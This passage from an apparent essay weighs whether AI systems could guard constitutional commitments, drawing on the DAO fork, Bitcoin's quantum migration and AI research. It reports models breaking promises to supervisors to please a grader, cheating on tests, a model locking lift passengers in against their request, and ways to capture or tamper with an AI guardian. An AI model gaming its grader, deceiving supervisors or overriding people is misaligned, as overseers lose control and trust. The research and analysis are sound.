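Non-enforcement should be the easiest route to close. Joseph Kabila stayed in office in the Democratic Republic of Congo for two years after his last term ended because officials and soldiers kept obeying him. An AI system that ran the treasury and the police's communications could have stopped taking his orders the day his term ended, and no official would have had to be the first to disobey. This would work only if the AI controlled something a president cannot govern without and ignored excuses from the president's staff.

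Kabila's excuses were not obviously false, though. The electoral commission blamed voter registration for the delay, and the constitutional court had let him stay. An AI would have had to decide whether to believe the commission and whether to follow the court, so the dispute would have shifted from whether to obey the constitution to how to interpret it.

Seizing power by force requires an armed group. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between coups, in which the state's own forces take part or stand aside, and rebellions, which have to defeat those forces. AI soldiers loyal to the constitution would prevent coups, but they would make rebellion hopeless only if they were far stronger than any opponent, and foreign armies could still invade. If the soldiers were loyal to their commander instead, a coup would be easier because the commander would have fewer people to win over.

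A workaround needs a successor whom the departing leader can trust, and AI enforcement would not change that. An AI that enforced the letter of Russia's term limit would have let Vladimir Putin become prime minister in 2008. One that enforced its purpose might have decided that he was still in charge and refused his orders, much as Guatemala's judges disregarded a divorce meant to evade the rules. But an AI allowed to decide who really runs a government would have more discretion than most constitutional courts. AI might also create new workarounds. A retiring president could leave behind an AI adviser trained to decide as he would, and a term limit written for people would not cover it.

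### Amendments and new constitutions

A double amendment needs only the majority required for any amendment. The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would accept a valid amendment, so this route would stay open. To close it, designers would have to instruct the AI that the unamendable clause also protects itself. Lawyers disagree about whether such clauses do, so the designers would be building in one side's answer. Peter Suber thought a change becomes law if officials and citizens accept it. If AI systems did most of the officials' work, the designers would have decided years in advance which changes those systems would accept.

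Replacing a constitution takes drafters, usually voters, and officials who transfer their loyalty to the new one. An AI instructed to obey whatever constitution is in force would switch too, but an AI instructed to obey one particular text would keep enforcing it, whatever the voters wanted. In 1788 the second AI would have kept enforcing the Articles of Confederation, because they required every state to agree to changes and Rhode Island held out until 1790.

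An AI could not prevent a replacement just by refusing orders, because people could set up courts, tax offices and police outside its control. It would have to be strong enough to stop people from doing so.

### Who reads the rule?

Reinterpretation is harder to assess. Presidents who asked judges to reinterpret a term limit nearly always succeeded, often because they had chosen the judges. An AI guardian would remove that advantage but would still have to apply a fixed text to facts its drafters had not foreseen.

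*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which GPT-4 was asked to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These forbid a robot to harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and the model locked them in for their own safety. Later, told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same rules because keeping them there now seemed more harmful.

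Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how often AI judges disagree. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving an honest picture of the risks. Three leading models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published rules. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among all three scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

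The rules themselves caused some of the failures. Where the five OpenAI models differed most from one another, the judges faulted all five answers in 9.7 per cent of cases, against 0.7 per cent where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues traced such failures to principles that contradict each other or allow several readings. They deliberately chose difficult requests, so ordinary ones would produce less disagreement. But difficult cases are the ones that matter for a guardian, because people seldom take clear ones to court.

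More detail helps, up to a point. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave newer models a long written constitution for spotting harmful content in real chatbot conversations. The three leading models still gave conflicting labels 191 times, partly because they differed in how they applied its instruction on how cautious to be in doubtful cases. A smaller model did worse, matching alarming keywords and overlooking the exceptions. A state that wanted to watch everybody would be tempted to use small models because they are cheap.

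Human courts limit this kind of variation through appeals and precedent, but He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards in the way developers train AI to follow written principles. They tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations: rewriting ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement among AI judges, and telling the judges which method of interpretation to use. Both made the judgments more consistent. That is useful, but consistency doesn't guarantee impartiality, since a court packed with a president's allies can also rule consistently.

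Developers can also rely less on rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which guides the training of the company's Claude models, distinguishes teaching clear rules and procedures from cultivating good judgment. Drafters of an unamendable clause face the same choice. Clear rules leave gaps, but a guardian that uses its judgment can read broad powers into a clause, as Turkey's judges did with the word "secularism".

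AI enforcement would also make reinterpretation easier if the government had a copy of the AI guardian. A government's lawyers get one chance to argue a case before human judges, whereas they could privately test ten thousand versions of an argument on the copy and submit the one that worked. Keeping the guardian secret would prevent this, but it would also prevent citizens from checking how the guardian interprets the rules.

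AI enforcement would therefore probably narrow this route for a precise rule, such as a ban on monarchy, and leave it open for a vague one.

### The code that was supposed to be final

Software already enforces some agreements without judges or police. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so no single keeper can alter it. Some blockchains run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2020) describes them as part of a decades-long effort to remove cost and ambiguity from written agreements. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which nobody can bribe or threaten.

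The best-known test came in 2016 on the Ethereum blockchain. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract, and its investors were to vote on what to finance. A hacker found that the program let users withdraw money repeatedly before it updated their balances. According to Fortune (2026), the hacker drained about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, when all ether was worth about $1.5 billion. If the code was the whole agreement, the agreement allowed these withdrawals.

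Nobody had the authority to give the money back. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the ledger in two unless everyone adopts it. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the software's development, Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that the decision could not be made by the foundation "or any other single entity".

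The fork took place on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had secured, into a contract that repaid the investors. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put support at roughly 85 per cent of miners, the operators who add new entries to the ledger. A minority refused to follow because they thought the reversal betrayed the idea of a smart contract. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin committed the foundation's resources to the new version, citing an online vote among other signs of consensus. He did not oppose the existence of other versions.

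Grimmelmann argues that this was always possible, because what code means depends on social agreement. In the programming language Python, the expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7 and 1.5 in version 3.7, so it has a definite value only once people have agreed which version they are using. In the same way, Ethereum's rules were whatever most of its users chose to run, and in July 2016 most of them switched to different rules.

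The argument is convincing about Ethereum. Automation had hidden the need for human cooperation without removing it, and the users escaped by replacement, leaving the old rules for new ones. But anyone who disliked the fork could stay on the old ledger, an option citizens usually lack because the same army cannot obey two rival constitutions. The DAO also held an unusually large share of the currency, so its rescue is weak evidence of how readily users would overrule the code in a smaller case.

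An AI guardian would depend on people in the same way if they owned, powered and repaired the computers it ran on. Grimmelmann's argument would stop applying only if the AI controlled and defended its own machines.

All the facts the DAO's code needed were on the ledger, but Grimmelmann points out that a smart contract for the sale of a car cannot detect whether the seller has delivered it. The contract relies on an "oracle", which may be a trusted person, a data feed or a group that votes on what happened. If the oracle is corrupt, the contract can fail even when its code is perfect. An AI guardian could compare many sources and would be harder to fool, but it would still depend on the people who install its cameras and compile its records.

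### When the lock itself fails

Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, is designed so that only the holder of a secret number, the private key, can spend a coin. The holder signs with the private key, and the software checks the signature against a matching public key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, and the software would then accept a thief's signature as valid. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the public keys for over 34 per cent of all bitcoin had been revealed.

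The proposed plan would phase out the old signatures. About three years after it took effect, nobody could send coins to the old kind of address. Two years later, an old signature would no longer be enough to spend a coin, and owners would also have to prove that they knew something a thief with a quantum computer would not, such as the master secret from which most modern wallets generate their keys.

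An earlier version, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (Lopp, 2025), warned that owners who failed to upgrade would "certainly lose access" to their money. The 2026 version refers to "additional friction", and would be "at most mildly confiscatory" if the extra proofs can cover most coins. But Lopp and colleagues know of no such proof for one of the oldest types of address.

The dispute became urgent in December 2026, when nine senior developers made quantum-resistant signatures their top priority and promised a draft by the end of January, according to TradingView's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* (2026). Their statement came a day after a US government warning about AI and cryptography. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns a great deal of bitcoin, rejected any freeze, according to Prior's *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027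 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (2026). In EconoTimes' *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* (2026), the executive Rob Hamilton argues against freezing about 1.1 million coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor.

Neither side can keep the original promise in full. A freeze would stop some rightful owners from spending their coins, and without a freeze, thieves could spend those coins. Bitcoin's design treats whoever holds the key as the owner, but quantum computers would let other people work out an owner's key. Courts face the same difficulty when they apply an old clause to new facts. Bitcoin's users will have to settle the dispute as Ethereum's did, by choosing which software to run.

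A cryptographic lock can also fail without a quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had found flaws in cryptographic methods now used online while testing its unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

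Replacement locks can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was at risk. Ivezic's *Crypto-Agility for Digital Assets and Blockchains* (2026) warns that blockchain plans allow for one change of cryptography, when blockchains need to be able to change it again.

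An AI guardian would need cryptography to tell genuine instructions and updates from forgeries. If nobody could replace that cryptography, one mathematical discovery might let an outsider take control. But anyone able to replace it would have a way to alter the guardian. The guardian could replace it itself, but people would then have to trust it to change nothing else.

### Whoever trains the guardian

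Governments that could not get around a court have often changed its members. If an AI enforced the commitment, a government could instead tamper with its training, its updates or the computers it runs on, and would need far fewer people to do so. South Africa's government had to pass public acts of Parliament to enlarge a court and the Senate, whereas a few engineers could alter a model overnight, and outsiders might not notice until the next disputed case.

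A constitution that protected an AI's rules but let a ministry decide how to train it would have the same gap as South Africa's, which let a simple majority decide the Senate's membership.

Developers train AI models using reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to get high scores from the grader. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

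Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of training. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

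| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "wanted" the task done | Broke it when the grader "wanted" honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across fourteen coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

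These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product OpenAI released. The tests covered coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to tasks of that kind. Still, the result weakens the hope of making an AI guardian trustworthy by writing it a good constitution. The promise was the same in both conditions, and whether the late model kept it depended mainly on what it had learned about the grader. Somebody who wanted to capture such a guardian could leave the constitution alone and change what the grader rewards, or perhaps only what the AI believes it rewards. Changing the belief took direct access to the model's training in this experiment, which did not test whether articles planted on the internet could do the same.

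More training may not solve the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, which leaves nothing for training to correct. Other recent evidence suggests that current systems do not follow assigned rules reliably enough to act as guardians. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which a new OpenAI model cheated on tests more often than any public model the evaluators had assessed in that way. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) describes serious misbehaviour by AI agents in simulations that covered models from six developers. The researchers were looking for such behaviour, so the simulations show that it can happen but not how often it does.

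Finnveden and colleagues' plan relies on reading an AI's intentions from its computations, and there has also been modest but encouraging progress towards this. A monitor of one Anthropic model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where it never mentioned one, though nobody knows how much the monitor missed.

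### Who can change the AI?

The table assumes an AI that does keep to its rules.

| Route | A state can retrain the AI | Rivals control it jointly | Nobody can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double amendment | Open, if the AI accepts valid amendments | Narrowed: every party must agree | Closed, if its rule protects itself |
| Replacement | Open, by retraining the AI to serve the new constitution | Narrowed: every party must agree | Closed, if it can stop rival institutions |
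| Reinterpretation | Moved to whoever writes the training instructions | Narrowed: the parties must accept the same reading | Moved to the AI and whoever supplies its facts |
| Capture of the guardian | Moved to whoever controls training, updates and hardware | Narrowed: needs secret tampering or joint consent | Moved to the period before anyone switches it on |
| Workaround | Open, unless the AI judges purpose | Open, through anything the pact omits | Narrowed, if the AI judges purpose |
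| Non-enforcement | Narrowed: clear breaches need retraining first | Closed for clear breaches | Closed for clear breaches |
| Seizure by force | Moved to seizing the AI's controls | Open to a party that outgrows the guardian | Closed, if it is stronger than every opponent |

Where a state can retrain its AI, most escape routes come down to retraining it. A president who can control the people who train the system no longer has to persuade judges, officials and soldiers separately, because they all rely on it. The commitment is then only as secure as the rules about retraining. This could be worse than having no AI enforcement, since Niger's army and Burkina Faso's protesters could act without anyone's permission.

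A pact among rivals is more likely to last because each party has a reason to watch the others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with different values could design an AI to represent a compromise and give it the military means to enforce that compromise. The parties could still end the pact by unanimous agreement, as they can with any treaty. Each would have to check that the deployed system is the one they agreed on and has no hidden loyalty to whichever side supplied the chips.

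The greater danger is a change in the balance of power, which Leeds and Savun found made alliances much more likely to end early. An AI guardian able to restrain a party that has become stronger than its rivals would itself be the strongest power, and close to being an AI that no one can alter.

If nobody could alter the AI, nobody could capture it after it started running, but any tampering done beforehand would be permanent. The AI's interpretation of its own rules would also be final. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model is least predictable when nobody is supervising it or when its supervisors have lost their leverage. An unalterable AI would be in that position permanently, so it might abandon the commitment itself even if people had no way to escape it.

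### Building in a lawful exit

An AI could also guard a rule that remains open to certain kinds of change. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For instance, an AI might enforce a term limit until voters repealed it by a set procedure.

Anyone who wanted to escape would then concentrate on the procedure, as South Africa's government did when it packed the Senate. The AI would therefore have to count the votes and also protect the right to vote and the appointment of anyone who takes part in the procedure. It would also have to judge whether a vote was free, because an AI that only counted ballots would have accepted Congo-Brazzaville's 2015 referendum despite the boycott and the suppressed protests. But an AI with the power to reject unfree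 votes could use that power to block a vote to limit its own authority.

Drafters could instead give that judgment to people by dividing the power to approve a change among several bodies. Suppose there are five bodies, that a would-be autocrat has a 20 per cent chance of controlling each one, and that those he does not control always refuse him. Suppose also that each body has an 80 per cent chance of approving a change that deserves to pass.

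| Approvals needed | Chance that the autocrat succeeds | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

The inputs are invented, but they show a serious drawback of requiring unanimity. The calculation assumes that the five bodies are independent. If one party appoints all five, the autocrat captures either all of them or none, and his chance is back to 20 per cent whatever the threshold. Drafters should therefore worry more about who appoints each body than about how many must sign.

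A delay would also help. Richard Albert's proposal to require two votes five years apart suits an AI guardian, because checking a date takes almost no judgment.

Updates are harder to handle. Rewriting ambiguous rules, as He and colleagues propose, makes AI judges more consistent, but whoever does the rewriting could amend the commitment without calling it an amendment. One answer is to run the old and new versions of the guardian on a large set of past and invented cases and publish every difference. Any update that changed an outcome would have to go through the full amendment procedure. Repairs to the guardian's cryptography could not wait five years, so they would need a faster route, which somebody could use to slip in a rule change. The comparison would catch a clumsy attempt, but not a change that takes effect only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

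The drafters could also let the guardian's authority expire after, say, twenty years unless voters renewed it. Voters who let a good guardian lapse by mistake could usually appoint another, but they might have no way to remove a bad one that had no end date. Expiry dates are easy to abolish, as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed in 1995 when they extended it indefinitely. The drafters would therefore have to ban permanent renewal and make that ban unamendable, a use of entrenchment that even Jefferson might have accepted.

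All of these procedures require people to be able to retrain the AI or switch it off. If they cannot, a vote to change the rule takes effect only if the AI complies. An autocrat could also use an off switch to escape the rule, but as long as AI systems behave as the late version of o3 did, having no switch is the greater risk.
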